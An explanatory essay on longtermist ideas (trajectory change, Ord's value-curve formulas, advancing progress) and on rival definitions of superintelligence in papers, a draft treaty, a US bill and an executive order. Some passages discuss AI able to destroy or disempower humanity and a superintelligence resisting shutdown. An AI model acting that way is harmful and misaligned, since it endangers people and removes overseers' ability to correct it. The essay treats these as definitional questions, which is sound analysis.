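Beckstead used "trajectory change" in the broad sense, which includes preventing extinction. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill used it in the narrow sense in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He wrote that people can improve the long-term future either by helping civilisation survive or by changing its trajectory so that life is better while civilisation lasts. He put the chapters on moral change and the lock-in of values under trajectory changes, and those on extinction, collapse and stagnation under safeguarding civilisation.

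Both senses remain in use. The EA Forum wiki entry *Trajectory change* counts existential risk reduction as a form of trajectory change. In the online discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a participant contrasted extinction prevention with "longtermist trajectory changes". He suggested that preventing extinction would attract more allies and that work on changing values would be more neglected. MacAskill agreed with this framing, which makes sense only if "trajectory change" is used in the narrow sense.

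The claim that trajectory changes matter more than existential risk is close to a truism in the broad sense of the term, because existential catastrophes are one kind of trajectory change. In the narrow sense, it is a bold claim that needs evidence. Someone who knows only MacAskill's usage could also misread Beckstead's advice to focus on trajectory changes as advice to stop working on extinction risk.

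The difference also affects how a foundation describes its budget. A foundation might spend $7 million on preventing extinction, $2 million on preventing the lock-in of bad values and $1 million on economic growth. It could truthfully report that 90% of its money goes to trajectory changes if the term covers extinction, or 20% if it doesn't.

The $1 million for growth is also hard to classify. Beckstead and the wiki entry both treat speeding up development as an alternative to trajectory change. But the entry defines a trajectory change as a persistent change to total value at every point in the long-term future, and reaching every stage of progress a year early would change the value at almost every point. The growth money could therefore count as spending on trajectory change, and the foundation's figure could be 100%.

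Even the narrow sense has an unclear boundary. If it covers every lasting change except changes in whether humanity survives, permanent stagnation is a trajectory change. But MacAskill groups stagnation with extinction in his book, and Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe. Writers can avoid most of these problems by naming the effect they mean, such as preventing extinction or improving the values that last.

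### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill's book also contains a three-part test for the long-term value of an event. Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is how much it depends on the event, rather than coming about anyway.

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, turned the test into formulas. The state of affairs, which they call a feature of the world, can be as small as a headache or as large as the existence of civilisation. Let V be the total value the feature contributes if the event happens, and T the time for which it is present. ΔV and ΔT are the differences the event makes to V and T. Then:

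- significance = ΔV / ΔT
- persistence = T
- contingency = ΔT / T

The product of the three is ΔV, the value that the event adds.

In their example, a feature can contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. It would be present only in the second and third periods without the event, but the event makes it present in all four, so persistence is 4. Half of that time is due to the event, so contingency is 1/2. Significance is the average value of the two extra periods, which contribute 1 and 8, so it is 4.5. The product 4.5 × 4 × 1/2 is 9, the same as adding 1 and 8 directly.

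The formulas work best when an event makes something last longer. If the event instead makes something better for the same length of time, ΔT is 0 and significance is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues offer a second version that avoids this problem by defining significance as V / T and contingency as ΔV / V. In the example these are 15/4 and 9/15, and 15/4 × 4 × 9/15 is again 9. However, contingency is harder to estimate in this version because it includes changes in quality as well as duration.

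When a change's effects are uncertain, multiplying its average significance by its average persistence can give the wrong expected value. Suppose a reform is equally likely to last 1,000 years and add 5 units a year, or to last 10 years and add 1 unit a year, and that it would never have happened without its campaigners. Its expected value is half of 5,000 plus half of 10, or 2,505. Multiplying the average significance of 3 by the average persistence of 505 years gives only 1,515, because the version that adds more each year also lasts longer. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this error by defining significance under uncertainty as the change in expected value divided by the change in expected duration.

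They present the test as a heuristic, and it is a good one for historical comparisons. But it does not distinguish between the different ways of changing a whole trajectory, which require another set of formulas.

### Ord's curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), Ord replaces Beckstead's collection of graphs with a single curve, v(t). Its height is the value of humanity at time t, in units of value per year. For a classical utilitarian, that is all the happiness in the world at that moment minus all the suffering. The total value of the future, V, is the area under the curve from the present until humanity's end. If that period lasts τ years and the curve's average height is v̄, then V = v̄ × τ. The value of a change is the area under the new curve minus the area under the old one.

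Calculating that difference would normally require knowing the shape of the whole future. Ord picks out four idealised changes for which a few numbers are enough:

- An advancement shifts the curve to the left, so that humanity reaches every stage of its development earlier by the same amount of time.
- A speed-up compresses the curve horizontally, so that people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.
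- A gain raises the curve by a fixed amount at every moment. Saving a species or a work of art could be a gain, if its value depends only on how long it lasts.
- An enhancement raises the curve by a fixed percentage. Better moral understanding could have this effect if it led people to make systematically better choices from then on.

The opposites of advancements, speed-ups, gains and enhancements are, respectively, delays, slow-downs, losses and diminutions. When people talk about "speeding up progress", they usually mean an advancement, in which progress gets ahead by a fixed amount and then continues at its normal pace.

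### The end date

The value of an advancement depends on whether it changes the date when humanity ends. Suppose humanity is worth 1 unit a year today and will be worth 12 units a year in its final year. An advancement of one year skips the coming year, which loses 1 unit, and brings everything after it forward. If the end date is fixed, humanity gets an additional year at the final level, which adds 12 units, so the net benefit is 11.

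If the end date also moves a year earlier, people reach the better times sooner but don't get an additional year of them. Only the year that humanity skipped is missing from the future, so the result is a loss of 1.

Ord calls the date of humanity's end exogenous if faster progress would leave it unchanged, and endogenous if faster progress would bring it forward. An end caused by the death of the sun would be exogenous. An end caused by a dangerous technology soon after its discovery would be endogenous, because if all progress came a year earlier, so would the discovery.

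The same distinction applies to speed-ups. After a 1% speed-up with a fixed end date, humanity goes through its original future in about 99% of the time and spends the remaining 1% at roughly the final level, which is an improvement if that level is above the average. If the end date moves, humanity has the same experiences but spends less time on each, which is a loss as long as the future is good overall.

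An advancement can also be temporary. If its effect disappears at some later time, its value is the curve's height at that time minus its height today, multiplied by the years advanced. It is therefore worth most if its effect ends at humanity's peak. According to Ord, Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste concerned a temporary advancement. Settling space earlier would advance the period of growth, but the stars would still burn out at the same time.

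### A worked example

Suppose humanity's value is 1 unit a year now (v₀) and will be 12 units a year at the end, v(τ). If the future lasts a million years (τ) and the average is 10 units a year (v̄), the total is 10 million units. In the table, δt is the number of years advanced, δv is the size of a gain, and γ is a multiplying factor, such as 1.01 for a 1% speed-up or enhancement. The last column uses the same v₀, v̄ and v(τ) but extends the future to a billion years.

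| Change | Formula for the value added | Million-year future | Billion-year future |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year advancement, end date fixed | (v(τ) − v₀) × δt | +11 | +11 |
| One-year advancement, end date moves | −v₀ × δt | −1 | −1 |
| 1% speed-up, end date fixed | (v(τ) − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | About +19,800 | About +19.8 million |
| 1% speed-up, end date moves | −v̄ × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | About −99,000 | About −99 million |
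| Gain of 0.01 units a year | δv × τ | +10,000 | +10 million |
| 1% enhancement | (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ | +100,000 | +100 million |
| Survival chance raised from 80% to 81% | (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ | +125,000 | +125 million |

The formulas for advancements and speed-ups are approximations for small changes. Ord calculates that if value changes by less than 5% a year, the formulas for the two pieces of an advancement of up to a year are accurate to within 5%. He thinks advancing progress by a year might take roughly a year's effort from everyone alive, so realistic projects would advance it by days.

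Ord treats near-term existential risk as a single gamble at the start, in which either a catastrophe leaves nothing of value or the future goes ahead as planned. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies it by 81/80, or 1.0125, so the survival figure is 1.25% of 10 million, or 125,000. The ordinary expected value rises by only 100,000, from 8 million to 8.1 million.

The two answers differ because Ord leaves out the 80% chance of surviving, which reduces the value of every change in the table by the same proportion. In ordinary expected value, the survival project adds 100,000, the enhancement 80,000 and the gain 8,000. Either convention works if the same one applies to every row. Comparing the survival project's 100,000 on the ordinary convention with the enhancement's 100,000 on Ord's would make them look equal, although the survival project is worth a quarter more.

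The last column shows which changes depend on how long humanity lasts. A future a thousand times longer makes every change a thousand times more valuable except the advancement, because an advancement only swaps one year for another, however many years are in between. But if the future's value grew exponentially until the end, an advancement would make every later moment better by the same percentage, as an enhancement does. Ord doubts that value can grow exponentially for so long. Physical limits on expansion through space suggest something closer to cubic growth.

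Ord advises comparing changes by looking at percentages. In the example, a year is one millionth of the future, so a one-year advancement with a fixed end date is worth as much as gaining one millionth of the gap between 1 and 12, or 0.000011 units a year. It is also worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.000088%, which Ord expects to be much easier than advancing all progress by a year.

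An enhancement and an improvement in survival have the same formula, so the one with the larger factor adds more value. Forethought, a research organisation, uses a model with the same structure, which multiplies humanity's chance of surviving by how well it flourishes if it survives. The framework therefore supports Beckstead's claim that lasting improvements can compete with existential risk reduction. But the sizes of the changes in the example are arbitrary, and the formulas don't show whether a 1% enhancement takes more resources to achieve than a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival.

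### What the formulas assume

Ord assumes that value is roughly quantitative and that we can add up the value of different times. Many moral theories allow this, including the view that counts total well-being and some that give less weight to additional people alive at the same time. But these assumptions exclude the view that what matters is the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, on which a longer future at the same level need not be better. Adding up value also makes the order of events irrelevant. A civilisation that rises steadily from 1 to 19 has the same value as one that declines steadily from 19 to 1, if they last equally long. People who care about progress for its own sake may reject this. The framework also leaves out moral considerations unrelated to value, such as unbreakable rules.

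The results also depend on giving distant years full weight. Economists often discount later benefits, and at a discount rate of 1% a year, a gain of 0.01 that lasted for ever would be worth about 1 unit instead of 10,000. Ord rejects such a rate because discounting money makes sense when later recipients will probably be richer, but the quantity being discounted here is value itself. He also points out that in experiments, people tend to be roughly indifferent to when benefits to others arrive.

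He leaves most of the uncertainty for later work. Apart from the initial uncertainty about survival, his formulas compare one definite future with another, and he assumes that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value. The second simplification matters little, because if a tenth of the value remained after an existential catastrophe, which he considers about the most that could, the survival figure would fall from 125,000 to 112,500.

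Uncertainty about duration can matter far more. If humanity survives the near-term danger but then faces a 0.1% risk of extinction every century, it can expect to last about 100,000 years instead of a million. If the average value stays at 10, the survival project is worth 12,500, the enhancement 10,000 and the gain 1,000. Their ranking is the same, but each is worth a tenth as much as before, which matters when comparing them with helping people alive today.

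The most demanding assumption is contingency. A true enhancement must be an improvement that would never have happened otherwise. Suppose reformers improve the world's values by 1%, but the same improvement would have happened anyway in 1,000 years. Their work then makes a difference for only 1,000 of the million years. At the average value of 10 units a year, it is worth 100 units instead of 100,000. If value during those early centuries is still near today's level, the work is worth about 10 units.

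The problem affects the other changes too. A scientific discovery benefits everyone who comes after it, but it isn't a gain if another scientist would have made it ten years later. A speed-up that would have happened eventually anyway is only an advancement. Ord thinks the agricultural revolution was probably only an advancement, since it happened independently in at least five parts of the world. The phonetic alphabet arose only once, so it may be a better candidate for a speed-up.

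Changes pass the test most easily when they involve something irreversible. Saving the last members of a species counts as a gain because nobody could have brought the species back later. Improving humanity's values shortly before they become fixed could count as an enhancement. Beckstead had already explained why later generations might not correct an earlier mistake. They may have different values and not see it as a mistake, or it may be a convention so entrenched that replacing it would take too much effort.

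Ord argues that existential risk reduction has an advantage here because an existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition. That is a good reason to expect the effects of preventing one to last. But any particular project may still have been unnecessary, since somebody else might have prevented the same catastrophe.

There is also little evidence about how long other changes can last. Ord suggests that a temporary change should count as lasting if it persists for at least a tenth of humanity's future, which in the example is 100,000 years. Among Beckstead's examples, Christianity is about 2,000 years old and the US Constitution is less than 250. These examples show that choices can shape societies for centuries, but the claim that they can do so for a million years needs a separate argument, such as one about lock-in.

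### Whether to advance progress

Ord applies his point about the end date to progress in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024). He argues that the case for speeding up progress is incomplete until we know what will end humanity's future. To many people it seems obvious that having all our advances in science, technology and values a year sooner would be good, because such advances have made people's lives longer and freer.

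Whether advancing progress is good depends on how humanity ends. Progress does not affect when the sun will die or when an asteroid or supervolcano would strike, so advancing it would be good if humanity ends in one of these ways. But faster progress could bring forward an end caused by nuclear war, the exhaustion of resources or slowly accumulating bureaucracy and decadence, in which case advancing it would be bad. Historians' evidence that progress has improved lives does not settle the question, because it does not show whether progress also shortens humanity's future.

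Ord suggests that economists have overlooked the problem because progress in their models often continues forever, so there is always another year to bring forward. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which each generation takes benefits from the next and the debt never falls due. Other models discount the future so heavily that a loss at the end counts for very little.

He does not claim that advancing progress is bad, and he leaves open which kind of ending is more likely. The possible gain is also much larger than the possible loss. In the worked example, a one-year advancement adds 11 if the end date is fixed and subtracts 1 if it moves. If the chance that it moves is p, the expected value is 11 − 12p, which is positive if p is below about 92%. Someone who thinks humanity will probably destroy itself could therefore still favour advancing progress, if they expect life to be much better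 at the end than it is now. This calculation assumes that the final level is 12 in both cases, but a civilisation that destroys itself early may never reach that level.

Progress could also change the amount of risk. In a speculative 2013 calculation, Beckstead supposed that going through the next 100 years of development in 99 years would make a war between nuclear powers slightly less likely. He multiplied four chances of 1% each: that such a war occurs, that it becomes a major nuclear war, that this causes extinction, and that the faster pace prevents it. The result is one in 100 million, which he multiplied by an expected future of 10 billion years to get 100 additional years of civilisation. He accepted that a similar calculation could give the opposite result. But he thought it unlikely that the effects would cancel out exactly, so the effect on risk probably matters more than the year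 gained.

Ord considers a version of this argument in which earlier progress brings forward protection against natural disasters. He doubts it because there is little natural risk to remove, while progress seems to be creating larger risks. Beckstead put the risk of a 10-kilometre asteroid at about one in a million per century, or one in 100 million per year. Avoiding one year of that risk is worth at most 0.1 units in the million-year example, a tenth of the value lost by skipping the year. In the billion-year future it is worth up to 100 units, so whether the result is positive or negative can depend on how long humanity would otherwise last.

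These calculations all concern advancing every kind of progress by the same amount. Advancing some kinds ahead of others, which Ord calls differential progress, could change the shape of the curve or the length of the future, and so be worth far more than an advancement. Defensive technologies might reduce existential risk, and moral progress might lead to better values before a lock-in. But if advancing everything would be harmful and advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything. Ord accepts that this could mean favouring moral and institutional progress, and perhaps delaying technological, economic and scientific progress.

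## Defining superintelligence

Anyone defining superintelligence has to decide whom the machine must outperform, on which tasks and by how much, and whether to define it by its abilities or by what it could do to the world. People make these choices so differently that some definitions may already cover products on sale, while others describe a machine that might never exist.

### Good and Bostrom

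The British mathematician I. J. Good gave an early and influential definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His "ultraintelligent machine" can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good's argument that such a machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion" depends on the breadth of this definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still.

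The argument for an intelligence explosion does not require a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, as the definition does. A machine that far surpassed people at designing machines could start the same process even if it was bad at writing novels. A machine that met the definition would not necessarily cause an explosion either, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

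Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He left open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person (nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example).

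Bostrom's better-known definition, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays. Unlike his earlier definition, this one doesn't mention the best human brains, so "human" could mean a typical adult or the leading expert in each field.

### Whom to compare it with

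A machine might surpass one brilliant person, every person, or humanity as a whole. The mathematician John von Neumann was outstanding in several fields, but a machine that beat him at everything could still lose to a chess champion and write worse fiction than a novelist. To surpass every individual, it would have to beat the best person at each task.

Surpassing humanity as a whole is much harder than surpassing any individual. Suppose that developing a drug takes 1,000 excellent chemists ten years, or 10,000 person-years. A machine twice as productive as the best of them would need 5,000 years to do the work alone. The machine surpasses every individual chemist but falls far short of the profession. Running 10,000 copies that divide the work perfectly would cut the time to six months.

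Whether a program is superintelligent can depend on whether the definition applies to one copy or to all the copies its owner can run at once. Most definitions don't specify which. For AI strategy, the copies' combined ability usually matters more, because a government or company would face all of them together.

### Which tasks, and by how much

Small changes in wording can greatly shift the threshold for superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. A paragraph of context describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the call that people endorse contains no definition.

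The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence more loosely, as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks", with no required margin. Bloomberg Law's article *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes it as AI "vastly more capable than humans", without specifying the range of tasks.

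On a list of 1,000 cognitive tasks, a machine that narrowly beats the best person at 600 and loses at the rest is a superintelligence by the press release's definition but not by the statement's. A machine that beats everyone by a wide margin at 995 would probably satisfy the statement and Bostrom's 2014 definition, but not Good's, which requires "all". The count also depends on how the list divides tasks, because a pocket calculator could be superhuman at half the list if arithmetic were split into 500 separate tasks.

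Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" avoids some of this, because nobody is interested in 500 kinds of arithmetic. But it leaves the choice of domains to the person applying the definition. A general might care most about strategy and hacking, and an employer about office work.

The margin is even harder to specify. Chess has a rating system in which a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about ten points to one, but wisdom and social skill have no comparable scale. Some tasks also have a ceiling. A sensible adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can greatly exceed people at it. But without a margin, a superintelligence would be hard to distinguish from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks.

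### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book, Bostrom described three ways in which an intellect could greatly exceed ours.

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A simulated brain running 10,000 times faster than a biological one could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. Bostrom imagined a planet with a million times the Earth's population. If a scientist like Newton or Einstein appears once in every ten billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive there at the same time.
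- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in the quality of its thinking. Bostrom compared this with the gap between people and other animals. A million chimpanzees with unlimited time would not prove a theorem.

Bostrom thought that any of these forms of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so the differences between them might not last. The differences still affect how someone would recognise a superintelligence. A speed superintelligence might give the same answers as a good human expert, in which case an exam with no time limit would show nothing unusual. An observer would have to measure how much work it completed in a fixed period, such as a week.

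The collective form also seems at odds with Bostrom's earlier exclusion of the scientific community. In his later view, whether a collective is superintelligent depends partly on how large and well organised it is. Today's institutions do not qualify, but a much larger or better-organised collective could. This matters for AI because a developer can run many copies of a model, which can exchange information far more easily than people can.

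### Defining it by what it could do

The definitions so far concern performance on tasks and leave open how much power the machine would have. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of superintelligence. An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same definition.

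Scher and colleagues define superintelligence by ability in their introduction, as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". A system could meet this definition but not the treaty's, or the reverse. A machine that surpassed people at everything might be unable to destroy humanity if it ran on an isolated computer and had no way to influence anyone, while a system that was superhuman at little except designing and spreading viruses might be able to. The treaty's wording also implies a comparison with humanity as a whole, since people would presumably resist.

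Under this definition, a system that could not destroy humanity would not be a superintelligence. The statement that a superintelligence could destroy humanity is therefore true by definition and gives no information about AI. Whether anyone can build such a system and whether it would use its power are also still open questions. The warning in the treaty's preamble that developing superintelligence would lead to everyone's death is still a substantive claim, because it depends on what the system would try to do and whether people could stop it from trying.

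Changing definitions partway through an argument can distort a risk estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that developers will build AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains, and a 20% chance that such AI, if built, could destroy humanity. Ignoring narrower systems, the chance of a superintelligence in the treaty's sense is 10%. Someone who takes the 50% from the ability-based definition and adds "superintelligence can destroy humanity" from the treaty would put that chance at 50%, five times the forecaster's estimate.

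The same thing can happen with control. In Hardin's press release, the actor Stephen Fry says superintelligence would "by definition" be a power people could neither understand nor control. Neither of the institute's definitions implies this. Fry's claim is a prediction about machines that outperform us, which may be right but needs evidence.

A treaty drafter might still want to define superintelligence by its capacity to destroy humanity, because a treaty, unlike a forecast, has to identify what its parties want to prevent. If a treaty banned AI that surpassed people at all cognitive tasks, a developer could claim that its system was legal because it wrote worse poetry than people do. States can also agree not to build something capable of destroying humanity without agreeing on what intelligence is.

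Nobody could safely test whether a system met the definition, since the only conclusive proof would be for it to destroy humanity. Scher and colleagues therefore rely for enforcement on other clauses, which limit training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. If a developer breaks these limits without authorisation, the parties must assume that it was trying to create a superintelligence.

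An inspector then has to measure computation instead of judging whether a machine could end the world, but the treaty would also cover a great deal of ordinary AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the treaty's limit. They defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

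The definition also depends on the state of the world as well as on the machine. If better vaccines and computer security made humanity harder to destroy, a program could stop being a superintelligence without any change to its code. That is reasonable if the word is meant to warn of danger, but it makes the definition awkward for tracking technical progress.

### A US bill, an accord and an executive order

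In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that meets either of two criteria. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed" people's mental abilities over a "broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

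The ability-based part of the definition is much wider than the usual meaning of superintelligence. It doesn't require AI to exceed human ability by any margin, so it includes AGI. If "human" means an ordinary adult and "broad range" means less than most tasks, it arguably also includes chatbots already on the market. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* paraphrased it as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, which would lead readers to expect the ban to affect only future systems.

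The disempowerment part also sets a lower threshold than the draft treaty. Undermining one government is a far smaller task than destroying humanity, though the summary gives it as an example of disempowering humanity as a whole. The House bill includes a separate pause on "advanced" AI, which it generally defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The Standard reported that the House and Senate versions had both gone to committee and neither had become law.

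The US president used the word still more broadly. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Dickey, a lawyer, explains in *AI by any other name?* that federal agencies must write "super intelligence" in official communications and other non-statutory documents. For now, the new term covers the same systems as the existing definition of AI in federal law.

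That definition comes from a 2020 act and covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set. This includes spam filters, so an agency that follows the order could describe its spam filter as super intelligence, even though the filter outperforms people only at sorting email.

The order gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* notes that changing the statute would take an act of Congress. Trump later said the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reported that neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave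 details.

Trump and six technology executives also signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on the day of the order. It commits the executives' companies to internal controls, internal checks of those controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the document at length, but neither that article nor the Hindustan Times account reports a definition of superintelligence. The accord can operate without one because its commitments apply to the companies' frontier (most advanced) models.

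The US and China use different names for their talks on AI. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) uses the American name, while China's statement, reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, 2026), calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference suggests that the governments have not agreed on a definition of superintelligence, and the names alone do not show whether the agenda covers everyday tools such as spam filters or systems that could cause human extinction.

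| Definition | Compared with | Range of tasks | Margin | Ability or effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any individual, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far | Ability |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much | Ability |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans, unspecified | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly | Ability |
| Future of Life Institute, statement | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly | Ability |
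| Hardin, press release | All humans | Most cognitive tasks | None stated | Ability |
| Scher and colleagues, treaty text | Humanity as a whole, by implication | Whatever destroying humanity takes | Enough to succeed | Effect |
| Sanders and Casar, ability | Humans, unspecified | A broad range | None, since matching is enough | Ability |
| Sanders and Casar, disempowerment | Humanity as a whole, by implication | Whatever disempowerment takes | Enough to succeed | Effect |
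| White House, executive order | Nobody | Any | None | Neither, since it covers all AI |

### Attempts at measurement

Researchers have tried to replace words such as "greatly" with a scale. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, rates AI separately for performance and generality. "Emerging" systems are about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" systems reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" systems the 90th and "virtuoso" systems the 99th. "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone.

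The chess program Stockfish had reached the top level of the scale in a narrow field, but Morris and colleagues reserved "artificial superintelligence" for a system that reaches it across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They placed the chatbots of 2023 at the "emerging" level of general ability. Their scale makes the comparison with people explicit, but a machine that barely beats every expert gets the same rating as one that beats them by a wide margin. They also left the list of tasks for later work, so the scale provided terms for describing systems but no test for rating them.

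*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) went further and produced scores. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The tests draw on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's results on different mental tests vary together. Hendrycks and colleagues divided cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total:

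- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Newer models have replaced both, so the figures are now mainly useful as an illustration of the method.

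The total score depends on how the abilities are weighted. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 44%. A total can also hide a crippling weakness. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory storage would score 90%, although a person who could not form new memories would struggle in most jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged this and published the separate scores alongside the total.

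"A Definition of AGI" scores AI systems on a scale that ends at 100%, the level of a well-educated adult, so it cannot show how far a system exceeds people. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark has the same limit, because people can solve all of its tasks. It puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The best frontier model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

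In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 test on the same day, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, passing information to the model and carrying out its actions. The foundation used its standard harness for the lower score, which it treats as the fair comparison between companies. The other harness used features OpenAI had designed to manage the information the model keeps in view.

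A score from a common harness is better for comparing models, but a score from the best available harness is better for judging what a model could do in the world, because its users can choose that harness too. The 37-point gap therefore partly reflects a disagreement about what counts as the system, as with the 10,000 copies of the chemist.

Neither score shows that Astra is a superintelligence. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, while the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Full marks would mean that a system can do what people can do in one kind of environment. They would not show whether it greatly exceeds people, or how it performs at science, negotiation or anything else.

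AI systems can also score well on benchmarks but perform poorly at work. *AISN 65*, a newsletter issue from late 2025, reported that the best AI agent could automate only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test built from paid work. That result is for an earlier generation of agents, but it is still a reason to check benchmark results against performance on complete jobs before calling a system superhuman.

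A test for superintelligence would need tasks that no person can do and a reliable way to check the answers. Unsolved problems in mathematics can meet both conditions, since a computer can verify a formal proof that no mathematician could find. Superhuman wisdom seems much harder to check, because a judge who is less wise than the machine may not be able to tell excellent advice from advice that only sounds good.

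### Drexler's objection

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, argued that the usual definitions wrongly suggest that advanced AI would be a single mind with its own goals. He described an alternative, comprehensive AI services, in which many systems each perform a limited task such as translating a document, designing a chip or planning an experiment. The services include developing new services.

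Together these systems could do everything people would want from a superintelligence, without any single machine surpassing humans at everything. They could also speed up AI research without the self-rewriting machine that Good's argument had encouraged people to imagine.

Drexler also thought that definitions such as Bostrom's confuse learning with competence. A gifted child learns quickly but cannot perform surgery, while a surgical system might operate superbly without learning anything from its patients. Someone who calls both "intelligent" may wrongly infer that a highly competent machine can also teach itself any new skill.

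Bostrom's definition partly answers this objection, since it doesn't mention goals and a well-coordinated set of services resembles his collective superintelligence. But the definition does require an "intellect", and it is unclear whether a marketplace of separate programs is one. If it isn't, the world could have superhuman performance at every task and still contain no superintelligence, and a law that banned only superintelligent intellects would not cover such a marketplace.

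Other critics doubted that AI would stay divided into services. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents, which choose their own actions, will outperform systems that only give answers, so buyers will prefer agents. Developers now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks, which supports the critics on commercial demand. This does not refute Drexler, who expected people to build some agents and denied only that advanced AI had to take that form. An agent with a limited assignment can still be a service in his sense.

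Drexler's distinction is most useful for judging arguments about risk. An argument that a superintelligence would resist being switched off must include a premise about its goals or training. That premise does not follow from high performance in virtually all domains, whether by one machine or a thousand.

### Ability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that the debate focuses too much on intelligence and too little on power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. In their view, intelligence is not a single scale on which a machine can surpass humanity.

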